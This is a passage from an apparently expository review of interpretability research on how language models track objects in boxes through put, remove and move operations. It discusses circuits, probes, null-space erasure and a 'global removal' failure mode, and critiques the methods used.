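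At the best layer, accuracy at "cup" was only 0.07 higher for the cup's colours than for the bowl's in Qwen2.5-3B, and 0.09 higher in Pythia-2.8b. With about 16 unrelated sentences in between, the advantage disappeared. This resembles the result for boxes prompts, where the mention probes could find the objects but the global probes could not place them. The study concludes that the model retrieves the association from the original sentence when needed rather than keeping it in a lasting store.

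The probes alone show only that very little of the association between the cup and its colour is present at the later mention. They don't show the model rereading, because "Consider the cup" contains no question about colour. The evidence for rereading comes from this result together with the lookback experiments, in which patching shows that a late token retrieves its answer from an earlier one. The colours also never change, so the model can safely return to the original sentence, whereas a box's description is out of date once an operation has changed the box.

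## Adding an object to a box

Put is the operation most like a description. Both "Put the ring into Box 1" and "the key is in Box 1" name an object and a box. Adding the ring doesn't move the key, so the model has to add a binding without removing one. If the lookback that handles descriptions also works for any of the operations, it should work for this one.

However, the number 1 now occurs twice before the query, so group C must find two earlier mentions, each of which leads to half of the answer.

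Tang and colleagues expected the "put" operation, which adds an object to a box, to work through a lookback like the one Prakash and colleagues had described for stories. They tested this mainly in CodeLlama-13B and repeated the experiments in Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model.

### A circuit for each object

Each prompt in this test has one put operation, and the queried box ends up with two objects, such as a key from its description and a ring from the put. Tang and colleagues ran path patching twice on these prompts, first to find heads that affect the probability of "key" as the next word, then to find heads that affect the probability of "ring". This gave them a description circuit and a put circuit, each with the four groups of heads known from Llama-7B. Group D is at the "1" of the description in the first circuit and at the "1" of the put sentence in the second.

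To score a head, they replaced its output with its output on a second text and compared the log-probability of the target object *o* before and after:

$$S^{o} = \frac{\log p^{o}_{\text{patch}} - \log p^{o}_{\text{orig}}}{\log p^{o}_{\text{orig}}}$$

Prakash and colleagues had used the same formula with plain probabilities in Llama-7B. They kept the heads with the most negative scores, because replacing those heads reduced the probability of the correct answer most. Logarithms reverse the sign. If a patch lowers the probability of "ring" from 0.4 to 0.1, the plain score is −0.75, but the logarithmic score is about +1.5, because the denominator is negative. Tang and colleagues still report discarding the positive scores and keeping the most negative, which would select heads that work against the answer. This is probably an error in the write-up, since they describe the resulting group A heads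 as raising the target object's score.

Their choice of second text may matter more. It has new objects but, in their example, the same boxes in the same order, whereas Prakash and colleagues had also randomised the box labels and the queried box. When only the objects change, a head that passes on only a position, such as "second", has the same output on both texts, so patching it should change nothing. The search in CodeLlama was therefore better suited to finding heads that carry objects than heads that carry positions, so the membership of groups B to D may be less reliable.

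To compare the circuits, Tang and colleagues calculated an overlap coefficient for each group, which is the number of shared heads divided by the size of the smaller set:

$$\text{overlap}(A, B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{\min(|A|, |B|)}$$

Here *A* and *B* are the two versions of a group. The coefficient is 1 if the larger set contains every head in the smaller one, however many others it has.

| Group | Active at | Heads in description circuit | Heads in put circuit | Overlap |
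|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | last token | 45 | 37 | highest |
| B | last token | 26 | 20 | clear |
| C | box number in the query | 25 | 40 | little |
| D | earlier box number | 10 | 21 | little |

CodeLlama-13B has 1,600 heads, so two random sets as large as the two versions of group A would share about one head by chance. The actual overlap in groups A and B makes sense because both groups act at the last token, where the model has to name an object regardless of which sentence it came from. Groups C and D act closer to the sentences.

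### Different heads, similar work

The small overlap in groups C and D might suggest that the model processes a put sentence differently from a description. But circuits can also differ when the underlying mechanism is the same. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits for the same copying task from five small Pythia models, varying only how common the tokens were. The circuits differed, even between repeated runs on equally common tokens. Yet the connections specific to one circuit also helped on the other inputs, and in every model but the smallest, a core shared by most of the circuits recovered at least 99% of their performance.

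Wording alone can change which heads a model uses. In *Finding Highly Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Tassis and colleagues (2026) traced a separate circuit for each of many prompts in which one person gives something to another and the model has to name the recipient. The heads depended mostly on the order of the names in GPT-2 Small, and mostly on the phrasing around the names in Pythia-160M. In Gemma-2-2B, both patterns were weaker and messier. Some roles moved from one head to another as the prompt changed. "The key is in Box 1" and "Put the ring into Box 1" also differ in wording, so we would expect some difference in heads even if the computation were the same.

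A better test is to exchange parts between the circuits and see whether they still work. *Same Task, Different Circuits* (Nikankin, Arad and colleagues, 2025) did this with models that accept both text and images. On average, the circuits for answering the same question about a text and about an image shared only 18% of their components. The parts that process the question and produce the answer could still replace each other with little loss, but the parts that read the text or the image could not.

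Tang and colleagues applied the method to one group of heads at a time. For group D, it works like this:

1. Take the description circuit and remove its group D.
2. Insert group D from the put circuit.
3. Fix all heads outside this mixed circuit at their average output.
4. Measure how often "key" is among the two most likely next words.

The researchers look at the model's top two words because the box contains two objects and the model may name either first. The reverse test checks whether the put circuit still finds "ring" when it uses heads from the description circuit.

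In CodeLlama, accuracy stayed higher after exchanging group D than after exchanging any other group, although the two versions share few heads and normally work at different tokens. Tang and colleagues conclude that both versions bind the object in a sentence to the box number. Later heads read the residual stream at "1" regardless of which heads wrote to it, so group C can use either version if both write the same kind of marker. Erasing a signal at the box number of a put sentence can make the model leave out the added object, which also fits their conclusion.

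However, accuracy would also stay high if group D did very little, and removing it from Llama-7B had made only a small difference. Nikankin and colleagues controlled for this by also inserting the same number of random components, which shows how much performance remains after a bad replacement. Tang and colleagues describe no such control for their exchange, so it is hard to tell whether the two versions of group D are equivalent or group D just has little effect.

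Gemma-2-2B had a similar pattern of overlap, high in groups A and B and low in C and D. But the exchange gave a different result, with every group except C largely interchangeable. The version of group C in the circuit seemed to affect whether it favoured the described or the added object. One would expect a difference there if separate heads locate the two earlier mentions of the box. The Gemma circuits are also less certain. The first put circuit performed too poorly, so Tang and colleagues added heads to each group until it reached 90% of the full model's accuracy on the added object. The description circuit found the described object more often than the full model did, which suggests that other heads in Gemma suppress that object.

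### Positions in the same subspace

Tang and colleagues also tested whether group B passes on the position of an added object, as it does for a described one. Their prompts for this have seven descriptions and two put operations, only one of which affects the queried box. A second text has different objects, with the descriptions in a different order and the two puts reversed. A shortened pair:

| | Descriptions | Puts | Box 1 contains |
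|---|---|---|---|
| First text | apple in Box 1, jade in Box 2 | map into Box 3, photo into Box 1 | apple, photo |
| Second text | cake in Box 3, orange in Box 1 | pear into Box 1, pin into Box 3 | orange, pear |

The researchers copied the vector at the last token, "the", from the second text into the first. If the vector carries object names, the model should favour the orange and the pear. If it carries positions, the model should favour the objects in those positions in the first text, which are the jade (second description) and the map (first "put"). Neither is in Box 1 in the first text, so the model should not otherwise favour them.

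Patching in the middle layers moved the model towards both the jade and the map. The effect was stronger for the map, which fits the earlier finding by Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger that position works best near the ends of a list. So the added object has a position that the model uses, but the model could either continue the numbering from the descriptions or start a new one for the puts. The test can't distinguish between these because both texts have seven descriptions before the puts, so "first put" and "eighth sentence" pick out the same object.

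The two positions could still travel separately, in different directions of the same vector. To check, Tang and colleagues looked for the smallest part of the vector that has the effect. They collected 500 last-token vectors from prompts without operations and computed their principal components, the directions in which the vectors vary most. They then trained a mask *m* that determines which components to copy. The technique comes from *Discovering Variable Binding Circuitry with Desiderata* (2023), where the mask selects parts of a model and training pushes the patched model towards a chosen answer. The loss for the boxes task is

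$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\text{logit}^{o}_{\text{patch}} + \lambda \sum_i m_i$$

The first term rewards a high score for the target object, and the second penalises every component that the mask keeps, with λ setting how strongly. (Tang and colleagues print the first term without the minus sign, which would train the mask to suppress the object.)

They trained one mask with the jade as the target and another with the map. Each mask recovered the effects for both objects about equally well, and almost as well as copying the whole vector. If descriptions and puts used separate subspaces, each mask should have copied the signal for its own target and lost the other. The masks also selected many of the same components, especially around layers 15 to 25, where the positions have their effect.

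This is the best evidence that put reuses the mechanism for descriptions. The components came from prompts without any operations, so the directions that vary when a model reads only descriptions are enough to convey the position of an added object. The set might lack a direction that only put operations use, but such a direction could explain little if the masks recover nearly the full effect. A second version of the experiment, with the orange and the pear as targets, gave a similar result for object names, with high overlap around layers 30 to 40. The position masks were also very similar in Gemma-2-2B.

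### Naming one object and leaving out the other

The circuits explain the first word of the answer. CodeLlama usually gets that word right after a single put operation, but rarely gets the whole answer right. The table shows results on prompts with one such operation and up to four objects in a box.

| | CodeLlama-13B | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|
| First object correct | 91% | 62% or 71% |
| Full answer correct | 19% | 1% |
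| Share of the box's objects named (recall) | 66% | 45% |
| Share of named objects that are in the box (precision) | 91% | 63% |

Tang and colleagues report both figures for Gemma's first object in different places. Some of Gemma's errors have little to do with boxes. In 15% of all cases it answered "key", apparently because "contains the key" is a common phrase. In another 15% it listed every object in the text.

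When CodeLlama made errors, it typically named the objects from the description or those from the put operation, and rarely both. This looks more like copying from one sentence than working out what is in the box. In the example, "key" and "ring" are both correct first words, so a model that always ignored one of the two sentences could still score 100% on the first object.

Tang and colleagues traced the circuits only on prompts where the first word was correct, and they averaged their patching results over many prompts. So an effect on both the jade and the map could mean that a single vector carries both positions, or that it carries one in some prompts and the other in the rest. The second would fit CodeLlama's answers better.

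The model might also find both objects but fail to list them. *Promote, Suppress, Iterate* (Yan and Jia, 2025) studied questions with several answers, such as the cities in a country. The models first raised the probability of all the answers, then suppressed the ones they had already given by attending to them. If lists of objects work similarly, naming the ring after the key requires suppressing "key", a step that a circuit for the first word doesn't include. A model can also end the sentence too early, and the prompts contained no worked examples to show that it should list everything.

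A higher score for the added object also does not always mean that the model has bound it to the right box. In another experiment, Tang and colleagues compared prompts with and without a put operation. The operation raised the added object's score even when the object went into a box other than the queried one. The score rose less than when the object went into the queried box, but the object's rank among possible next words improved by a similar amount. Much of this effect probably comes from mentioning an object that had not appeared in the text before.

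The experiments therefore suggest that CodeLlama gives an added object a position and retrieves it much as it retrieves a described one. They do not establish that the static mechanism fully handles put operations, because the circuits do not show how a model combines the added and described objects into a complete answer. Llama-3.1-70B would be better for studying that, since it answers far more reliably when given worked examples. Tang and colleagues did not trace its put circuit because path patching takes a lot of compute in such a large model.

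## Removing an object and moving it to another box

After "Remove the lamp from Box 2", the model should name only the coin. Removal is harder to study than put because the correct answer leaves an object out. To trace a put operation, researchers look for attention heads without which the model is less likely to name the ring. After a successful removal, the answer contains no word that they could trace back to the operation.

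Patching also needs a second text, and many of the obvious choices are invalid. In a put sentence, researchers can replace the ring with any object that isn't yet in the text, but in a remove sentence, they can only replace the lamp with something already in Box 2, unless they also change the description.

Tang and colleagues therefore combined three other methods. They compared the model's scores with and without a removal, trained probes on the remove sentence, and erased what the probes had found. They worked mainly with CodeLlama-13B, again without worked examples.

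After a single removal, CodeLlama got the first word right 84% of the time. For boxes that still held something, it got the full answer right only 32% of the time. It named 83% of the objects in the box, but only 54% of the objects it named were there. The model tends to leave objects out after a put operation, but after a removal it names too many. It either lists everything the box held at the start, including the removed object, or adds objects from nearby boxes to the remaining ones.

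### Scores with and without a removal

If the remove sentence is what keeps the lamp out of the answer, adding that sentence should make the lamp less likely. Tang and colleagues tested this for removals from the queried box and from another box. In this shortened version, the query is always about Box 2:

| Removal from | Descriptions | Added sentence |
|---|---|---|
| the queried box | The key is in Box 1, the lamp and the coin are in Box 2. | Remove the lamp from Box 2. |
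| another box | The lamp and the coin are in Box 1, the key is in Box 2. | Remove the lamp from Box 1. |

Tang and colleagues ran each text with and without the added sentence, using 500 pairs of each kind. At the last token, they recorded the logit for "lamp" (the raw score that the model turns into a probability) and the word's rank among all possible next words. They always removed the first object in a box. Models tend to list objects in the order they were mentioned, so a correct answer has to start with a different word after the removal.

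In the second row, the lamp would not be in Box 2 even without the removal. A model that ties each removal to its box should therefore treat the lamp in this row like any other object outside the queried box.

The removal raised the logits of most objects in the text, even some of the removed ones. The logits of objects removed from the queried box rose least, by close to zero on average, and these objects fell in the ranking only because the logits of other objects rose more. Objects removed from a box other than the queried one also fell behind the objects that the operation didn't mention. This difference was highly significant, though smaller than for objects removed from the queried box.

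The general rise probably has little to do with removal. A prompt without worked examples gives the model few clues about what should follow "contains the", and another sentence about objects and boxes makes it clearer that the answer is an object. With two worked examples, objects that the removal sentence didn't mention barely changed rank, and in some models they fell. In most models, removed objects still fell further than unmentioned ones, and they fell furthest when they were removed from the queried box.

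The remove sentence also mentions the lamp a second time, which may make the word more likely. Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026), in *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, describe a similar effect for instructions such as "don't mention knives". Probes detected a forbidden concept in Llama-3.1-8B more easily than one the prompt had never mentioned. At the last token, this difference peaked in the early layers and then shrank, while concepts the model was free to mention remained detectable. In both cases the prompt has to name the thing the model should leave out, although an instruction about wording is different from a fact about a box.

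A relative fall could also explain why CodeLlama does so much better on the first word than on the full answer. The model only has to rank the coin above the lamp to get the first word right. For the full answer, it must also end the sentence there instead of adding "and the lamp", and ranking the lamp second may not be enough to prevent that.

The main results include only prompts where the model's first word was correct. This could exaggerate the effect, because it excludes prompts where the removed object ranked first. Tang and colleagues checked this by adding the failed prompts. The change in logits did not depend on whether the model was right, and the fall in rank was slightly smaller when it was right. So the filter did not create the effect, and the errors probably have a cause other than a lack of suppression.

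The stronger effect in the queried box suggests that the model makes some use of the box number. The ranks alone are weak evidence, since an object near the top of the ranking can fall much further than it can rise. But the same difference appeared in the logits, which have no such limit. Tang and colleagues conclude that the model has a box-specific mechanism, but that it is too weak to override the general one.

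Models from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Mistral families gave similar results. Training on code, which helps with entity tracking, does not seem to cause the effect. Of three models that the paper counts as having no code in their pretraining, Llama-2-13B and Mistral-7B showed the effect for removals from another box and Llama-2-7B did not.

### Reading a remove tag

The model must get some signal from the remove sentence to make the lamp less likely at the last token. Tang and colleagues suspected that the model marks the removed object with a remove tag while processing that sentence. To find the tag, they used the 700 probes described earlier, which classify each pair of a box and an object as "does not exist", "exists" or "removed". They trained one set of probes on the object tokens of all descriptions and operations, and another on the box numbers.

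Average accuracy again means little, because most object-box pairs never occur in a text. Accuracy for the pair in the current sentence, such as the lamp and Box 2 in "Remove the lamp from Box 2", is more useful. It was high at both tokens and somewhat higher at the box number.

This test is easier than it may seem, because a probe could predict the state mostly from the verb. The right state for that pair is always "removed" in a remove sentence and always "exists" in a description or a put sentence. The tag at "lamp" may reflect little more than the word's position after "Remove the", although that could still be what the model uses.

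The probes' weights give a rough idea of how the model represents the states. Just before layer 5, the directions for "exists" and "removed" at the box number are almost opposite, and both are close to perpendicular to the direction for "does not exist". So the model may represent presence and removal as two ends of one scale, separate from whether the pair has appeared.

The tags also seem to stay within their own sentences. If the text continues with "Remove the key from Box 1", a model that accumulated tags would also store the lamp's removal at that "1". The probes for all pairs mentioned up to that point failed, which suggests, with the reservations described earlier, that the model doesn't accumulate them.

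### Erasing the tag

To find out whether the model uses these signals, Tang and colleagues erased them and let the model answer. Suppose *W* is the matrix of a probe's weights, with one row for each of the three states, and *h* is the residual stream at the token. The probe computes *Wh* (plus a constant) and chooses the state with the highest value. The researchers replaced *h* with its projection onto the null space of *W*, which contains all vectors that *W* turns into zero:

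$$h' = h - W^{\top}(WW^{\top})^{+}\,W h, \qquad\text{so that}\qquad W h' = 0$$

The subtraction removes everything in *h* that the probe responds to and leaves the rest of the vector unchanged. The probe then gives the same output for every sentence. The plus sign marks a generalised inverse.

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) show why this step is necessary. A probe on BERT, an early language model from Google, was right 85% of the time about whether a word began a phrase, compared with 59% for always giving the more common answer. But when they erased this information from BERT's last layer, its accuracy at predicting words stayed at 94%. Erasing information about parts of speech, which probes could also read, lowered that accuracy a lot.

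For removal, an erasure succeeds if the model names the lamp again and still names the other objects in the box. The second condition rules out cases where the model just breaks down. For each operation, Tang and colleagues used 100 prompts that the model had originally answered correctly.

| Operation | Effect of erasing at the object token | Effect of erasing at the box number |
|---|---|---|
| Remove | the removed object returns | no effect on the removed object |
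| Put | the added object disappears, but often the described one does too | the added object disappears and the described one stays |

The successful erasures were all in early layers, with the best results around layer 3. Llama-3.1-70B showed the same overall pattern.

The result at the box number is unexpected, because the probes did better there than at the object. Either the model does not use the signal at the box number after a removal, or the erasure missed part of it. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), who developed the erasure method in *Null It Out*, warn about the second possibility. A new classifier can often still recover the information after one projection, so they repeat the projection until a linear classifier does no better than guessing the most common class. After 35 rounds of removing gender from word vectors, a linear classifier's accuracy fell from 100% to 49%,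 but a small nonlinear network still reached 85%.

Tang and colleagues describe erasing only the directions of the original probe, so the model could have used the information that remained. But they also tried several stronger interventions at the box number. They erased the signal in the first *n* layers and in the last *n* layers, pushed it from "removed" across the probe's decision boundary, and strengthened the signal for "exists". None of these brought the object back into the model's answer. The erasures did work at the box number of a put sentence, so the method isn't generally too weak for that token. In their swap and assignment experiments, Wu and Shomali found a similar gap between the information in an operation's tokens and the information the model uses to answer.

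An erasure can also destroy too much. Elazar and colleagues controlled for this by removing the same number of random directions. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated their experiment in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* and found that this control can fail. They needed 779 projections to erase grammatical relations from BERT, and 779 random projections did even more damage. Newer methods needed only 41, and that many random projections barely affected the model. A three-state probe has at most three directions, so general damage is unlikely to explain why the lamp returns.

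More plausibly, erasing at "lamp" makes it unclear which object the sentence is about. The probes for the lamp have to distinguish it from 99 other objects, so their directions probably include part of the word's identity. If the sentence in effect becomes "Remove the something from Box 2", nothing in it identifies the lamp as the object to leave out. Results for put operations partly fit this explanation. When Tang and colleagues erased the signal at the added object's token, CodeLlama often named wrong objects, though usually as many as before. In about 80% of these errors, it named an object mentioned just before or after the right one. The erasure evidently disturbs more than a marker of whether an object is present or removed.

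The model relies on something at the object token, whether it is a separate tag or the combination of "Remove" and "lamp".

### Removal from every box

The location of the tag matters because of word order. In "Remove the lamp from Box 2", the box number comes after "lamp", so a tag on "lamp" can record that the lamp is removed but can't get the box from this sentence. If a later head uses only this tag, the tag counts against the lamp whichever box the query is about, and the model treats the lamp as removed from every box instead of just Box 2.

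This agrees with the comparison of scores, in which a removed object scored lower even when it was removed from a different box. Tang and colleagues call this effect global removal. It causes no errors in the standard boxes task because each object is in only one box, so an object removed from its box is no longer in any box. The next section describes a more direct test, which uses texts where an object is in more than one box.

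The erasures alone would not establish global removal. They show that the model depends on the object token, but it could combine the tag there with the box number from a different token. The lamp's token might also contain the box in some form, because the model can attend to the earlier description, which places the lamp in Box 2.

### No known circuit

Researchers know less about what happens between the tag and the answer. For descriptions and put operations, they could follow an object's position from one group of heads to the next. Tang and colleagues looked for an equivalent for removal but found no complete circuit.

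They did find some signs that position is involved. In CodeLlama, an object removed from another box fell further in the ranking when that box was close to the queried one in the text. The effect was weaker when the queried box was in the middle of the list. This pattern resembles the blurred positional signal that other researchers found for descriptions, so the model might use position to undo a binding as well as to make one. But objects that had not been removed showed a similar pattern, so at least part of the effect is not specific to removal. Two worked examples largely eliminated the effect for removed objects in CodeLlama, but not in Gemma-2-9B.

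Tang and colleagues tested directly whether the model passes on the position of the removed object by copying the activations of the remove sentence from one text into another. In the first text, the object that came first was removed. In the receiving text, the box contained an orange and an apple, and the apple was removed, so the correct answer was "orange". If the model passes on position, the copied activations should put the tag on the orange, which came first, and the model should answer "apple".

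The researchers patched the object, the box number, the period and finally the whole sentence. Even patching the whole sentence produced the expected change in only about 15% of 200 prompts. The effect was strongest around layer 13, close to the layers in which position matters for put operations. Position therefore seems to account for some of the signal, but most of it must take another form.

A removal circuit would probably include heads that attend to the removed object and lower its score. Ramnauth and Scassellati observed a possibly related pattern in Llama-3.1-8B. Overall, the model attended slightly less to words for a forbidden concept than to words it was allowed to use, but some heads in the middle layers attended more to the forbidden ones. These heads might help the model avoid the concept, but attention patterns alone are not enough to establish this. Switching off similar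 heads in the boxes task would be a useful experiment.

### Moving an object

"Move the apple from Box 0 to Box 1" means to remove the apple from Box 0 and put it into Box 1. To test whether models also process a move as these two operations, Tang and colleagues erased the signals for each one.

Erasing the signal at "apple" made the model name the apple in Box 0 again, as it did in a remove sentence. Erasing it at the old box's number did not. For the new box, the signal at the box number mattered, as in a put sentence, and erasing it made the model leave the apple out. Tang and colleagues conclude that a move adds a remove tag to the object and a signal for presence to the new box.

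The object's token poses a special problem for the probes. In a move sentence, the apple is "removed" from Box 0 but "exists" in Box 1, and at "apple" the model hasn't yet read either number. A probe that sees only "Move the apple" can't tell whether its own box is the old one or the new one, so it should be right about half of the time. A third of the operations are moves, which limits the accuracy over all operations to

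$$1 - \tfrac{1}{3}\cdot\tfrac{1}{2} = \tfrac{5}{6}$$

or about 0.84, as Tang and colleagues round it. The best object probes in Llama-3.1-70B reached the same figure. In CodeLlama, most of the errors at object tokens came from moves, while the probes at box numbers had no such difficulty.

This limit applies only if the model has no record of where the apple already is. An object can only leave the box it is in, and the description has put the apple in Box 0. If the token "apple" carried the current location in a form these probes could read, the probes should be able to identify the old box and exceed 0.84. They don't exceed it, which is weak evidence against a running record and makes it less likely that the remove tag on an object contains the object's box.

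This account of moves is incomplete. If the tag at "apple" counts against the apple in every box, it should also do so in Box 1, where the apple is the right answer. Either the signal at the new box number must be strong enough to outweigh the tag, or the model must somehow link the tag to Box 0. The weak box-specific mechanism might contribute here. Comparing scores with and without a move would show whether the apple's score drops at its destination, but Tang and colleagues made this comparison only for put and remove. Their experiments use moves that name the object; a later section covers sentences that move "the contents" of a box.

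### Tags in longer texts

At layer 5, where the signal is clearest, the probes for the tags at the box numbers became steadily less accurate from the first sentences of the prompt to the last. This decline was steeper without moves. The probes at the object tokens were nearly perfect throughout the prompt when moves were left out. Llama-3.1-70B showed the same difference between the two sets of probes.

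An existing tag can't fade, because the KV cache keeps it unchanged. The decay of the tag that Tang and colleagues describe therefore means that box numbers in later sentences carry a weaker signal when the model first processes them, or at least one that the probes decode less well. The probes' training data may have contributed. Every sequence of twelve operations also appears in shorter versions, with one operation, two operations and so on, so early operations were much more common in the data than late ones. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the object probes had the same training data and remained accurate.

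Tang and colleagues suggest that models make more errors in longer texts partly because the tags weaken, and that writing out intermediate steps helps because each step covers a shorter stretch of text. For removals, their own erasure experiments conflict with this explanation. The signal weakens at the box number, where erasing it made no difference, but remains steady at the object, where the model uses it.

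This was also tested causally by erasing signals at layer 3 in longer prompts, where one operation affected the queried box. Erasing the tag at the object brought the object back about equally often wherever the removal came in the text, so weakening tags don't straightforwardly explain why accuracy falls after removals.

They might matter more for additions, because there the model does use the signal at the box number. But erasing that signal had a larger effect near the beginning and end of the text than in the middle, as with the positional signal in long lists of descriptions, so the effect did not decline steadily either. When the erasure failed, the model usually left out the added object but also lost some of the original ones.

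These tests cover only prompts the model originally answered correctly, so the tags could still be weaker in prompts it gets wrong. The comparison of scores showed no sign of this, at least after a single removal.

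## Failures that the standard dataset cannot show

A model that treats a removed object as gone from every box is following the wrong rule, but it still gives the right answers on the standard boxes task. Consider this text: *The apple is in Box 0, the key is in Box 1, the coin and the lamp are in Box 2. Remove the lamp from Box 2.* The correct rule removes the lamp only from Box 2, while the global rule removes it from all three boxes. Both rules leave the apple in Box 0, the key in Box 1 and the coin in Box 2, because the lamp was only in Box 2 to begin with.

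The standard dataset cannot reveal this problem because each object is in only one box and every removal names the box that holds it. According to Tang and colleagues, the dataset also never puts a removed object back. A larger or longer test of the same kind would therefore not reveal the problem either.

Kim and Schuster left out instructions that empty a box because these reveal the box's final state, but "Remove the lamp" reveals the lamp's final state in much the same way. A model can infer from this instruction alone that the lamp is not in any box.

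Other tests have the same gap. Oh and Demberg's swap prompts also use a different object for each box. In Drożdż and Heilbron's stories, characters only pick up, carry and put down objects, so the near-perfect scores of 70B models on those stories are not evidence that the models handle removal correctly.

### Three cases that separate the rules

Tang and colleagues wrote three kinds of text for which the two rules give different answers. Here they are in shortened form, with the objects from the running example:

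| Case | Text | Correct answer | Answer under global removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal from the wrong box | The apple is in Box 0, the key is in Box 1. Remove the key from Box 0. Box 1 contains | the key | anything but the key |
| Same kind of object in two boxes | The lamp is in Box 0, the coin and the lamp are in Box 2. Remove the lamp from Box 0. Box 2 contains | the coin and the lamp | the coin |
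| Removed object put back | The apple is in Box 0, the key is in Box 1. Remove the key from Box 1. Put the key into Box 0. Box 0 contains | the apple and the key | the apple |

Tang and colleagues generated 300 prompts for each case and let CodeLlama-13B and Llama-3.1-70B complete them, always taking the most likely next word. The failure rate is the share of prompts in which the model behaved as if the object were gone from every box. They then erased the remove tag in the failed prompts, having earlier traced it to the object's token in the removal sentence. The repair rate is the share of failures in which erasing the tag brought the object back.

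| Case | Model | Recall | Precision | Failure rate | Repair rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removal from the wrong box | CodeLlama-13B | 0.50 | 0.61 | 84% | 66% |
| | Llama-3.1-70B | 0.60 | 0.63 | 49% | 59% |
| Same kind of object in two boxes | CodeLlama-13B | 0.69 | 0.85 | 56% | 73% |
| | Llama-3.1-70B | 0.75 | 0.85 | 27% | 74% |
| Removed object put back | CodeLlama-13B | 0.61 | 0.85 | 62% | 24% |
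| | Llama-3.1-70B | 0.99 | 0.97 | 1% | 50% |

Recall also counts the other objects in the queried box, so it can be as high as 0.50 when the failure rate is 84%. With 300 prompts, chance would shift a failure rate by at most about six percentage points, so the differences between the two models are real.

Removal from the wrong box produces the most failures, but it is the least convincing case. "Remove the key from Box 0" is impossible to follow if the key is in Box 1. A person might assume that the writer mixed up the boxes and meant to remove the key, so leaving it out is reasonable. The text with two lamps is not ambiguous in this way, because the removal is possible and the sentence specifies which lamp to remove. The 56% and 27% are therefore better estimates of how often removing an object from one box wrongly affects the model's answer about another.

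In both cases, the operation names only a box that the query doesn't ask about, so a model that ignored operations would get every answer right. Kim and Schuster found that Flan-T5, a version of T5 trained to follow instructions, did mostly repeat the initial contents. The new cases are therefore informative only alongside ordinary removals, which such a model gets wrong.

Tang and colleagues also don't report how often the models leave out the same object when the text contains no removal. Some omissions would surely occur anyway, because CodeLlama often fails to list everything in a box.

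An older variant of the task resembles the text with two lamps. Kim and Schuster wrote scenarios with, for example, a red guitar in Box 0 and a blue one in Box 2, and left out the colour whenever a box held only one guitar. "Move the guitar from Box 2 to Box 6" then refers to the blue guitar, which a model can tell only from the box number. A tag that counted against guitars in general would also make the red one disappear. GPT-3.5 did better than chance on these scenarios, though its advantage over chance shrank quickly as the number of operations grew, and GPT-4 did considerably better. Kim and Schuster grouped the results by number of operations, so they don't show whether the errors were missing guitars. The models' answers would be worth checking for this.

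### Why the repair fails when an object comes back

For the first two cases, the repair rates suggest that most failures come from the removal sentence. In CodeLlama, erasing the tag would cut the failures on two-lamp texts from about 168 to 45 out of 300. If the model had forgotten the second lamp, erasing the tag at the word "lamp" in the removal sentence should rarely help. The rates somewhat overstate the effect, because Tang and colleagues tried the erasure at one layer at a time and report the best layer.

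They present this as a proof of concept, and it would not work as a general fix. Erasing the tag in the two-lamp text helps with a query about Box 2. But after ordinary removals, the same erasure causes a model to name the removed objects again, so the answer to a query about Box 0 would probably include the lamp that had just been taken out. Using the repair would require knowing in advance which removals the model should disregard.

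When the object is put back, the repair works in only 24% of CodeLlama's failures. Tang and colleagues think this is because the model also has to get the order of the operations right. If it gathers "remove the key" and "put the key" in parallel, it has to determine which came last, and erasing a tag doesn't help with that.

This explanation seems incomplete. If the erasure really cancelled the removal, the model wouldn't need to know the order of operations. It would be left with a description that places the key in Box 1 and a put operation that places it in Box 0, and the put operation alone is enough to name the key. Even without the erasure, order isn't strictly necessary, because the removal concerns Box 1 and the query concerns Box 0. A model that tied each operation to its box could answer correctly whichever came first.

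Another possibility is that something other than the removal often causes the failure. Even without a removal, CodeLlama often names only the described objects after a put operation, with recall and precision fairly close to those here, though the comparison is rough because the boxes in that test could hold more objects. If the model would have omitted the added object anyway, erasing the remove tag would not bring it back. A simple control would keep the removal but put a new object, such as a ring, into Box 0. If CodeLlama omitted the ring about as often as it omits the key, most of the 62% would have little to do with global removal.

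### What the larger model's 1% means

When an object is removed and then put back, Llama-3.1-70B almost always outputs that object. This is hard to reconcile with the strictest version of global removal, in which the tag deletes the object from every box regardless of the rest of the text. The model's repair rate of 50% means little, because its failure rate of 1% amounts to two to four prompts.

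The model doesn't reliably remove an object from only one box either, or it would not omit the second lamp in 27% of prompts. The results fit better if the tag lowers the object's score in every box but other information can outweigh it. For Llama-3.1-70B, a put operation after the removal seems to be enough to outweigh the tag, while a description before the removal often is not. Moves require something similar, since other information must also outweigh the moved object's own tag.

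The model might favor the put operation because it comes later or because it is a stronger signal than a description. Reversing the two sentences would help distinguish these explanations. If the text puts a second key into Box 0 and then removes the first key from Box 1, the correct answer for Box 0 still includes a key. A model that relies on the put operation coming last should omit that key more often in this order.

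In both models, removing an object from one box affects answers about other boxes, but how often this causes an error depends on the model and the rest of the text. The general claim that "language models remove objects globally" is therefore too strong. The sample prompts also contain no worked examples, although such examples greatly improve Llama-3.1-70B's accuracy on the ordinary task. Both models are far behind the best current ones, so these failure rates are a poor guide to how often the best models fail.

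### Other limits of the design

Some of the choices that make the experiments possible, such as word order, also restrict what they can show. Tang and colleagues adopted the reversed descriptions that Prakash and colleagues had used to prevent simple copying, and also named the object before the box in their operations.

The removal sentences name the object before the box, so a tag on "lamp" cannot depend on the box named in the same sentence. It could depend on the box if the sentence were "From Box 2, remove the lamp". Kim and Schuster's alternative wording for removals, "Take the furby out of Container A", also names the object first. Global removal might therefore result partly from how the prompts are phrased, which would be easy to test by changing the word order.

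Most of the experiments also exclude empty boxes, because they don't fit a prompt ending in "contains the". This leaves out the simplest removals, where a box loses its only object and the correct answer is that it is empty. CodeLlama answered 5% of queries correctly when one operation had affected the box. The figure was 13% when Tang and colleagues left out empty boxes, though at least part of this gap comes from the format. Drożdż and Heilbron avoid this problem by asking where an object is instead of what a place contains. For removals, "Where is the lamp?" would be a useful question, as long as the model is allowed to answer that it is in none of the boxes.

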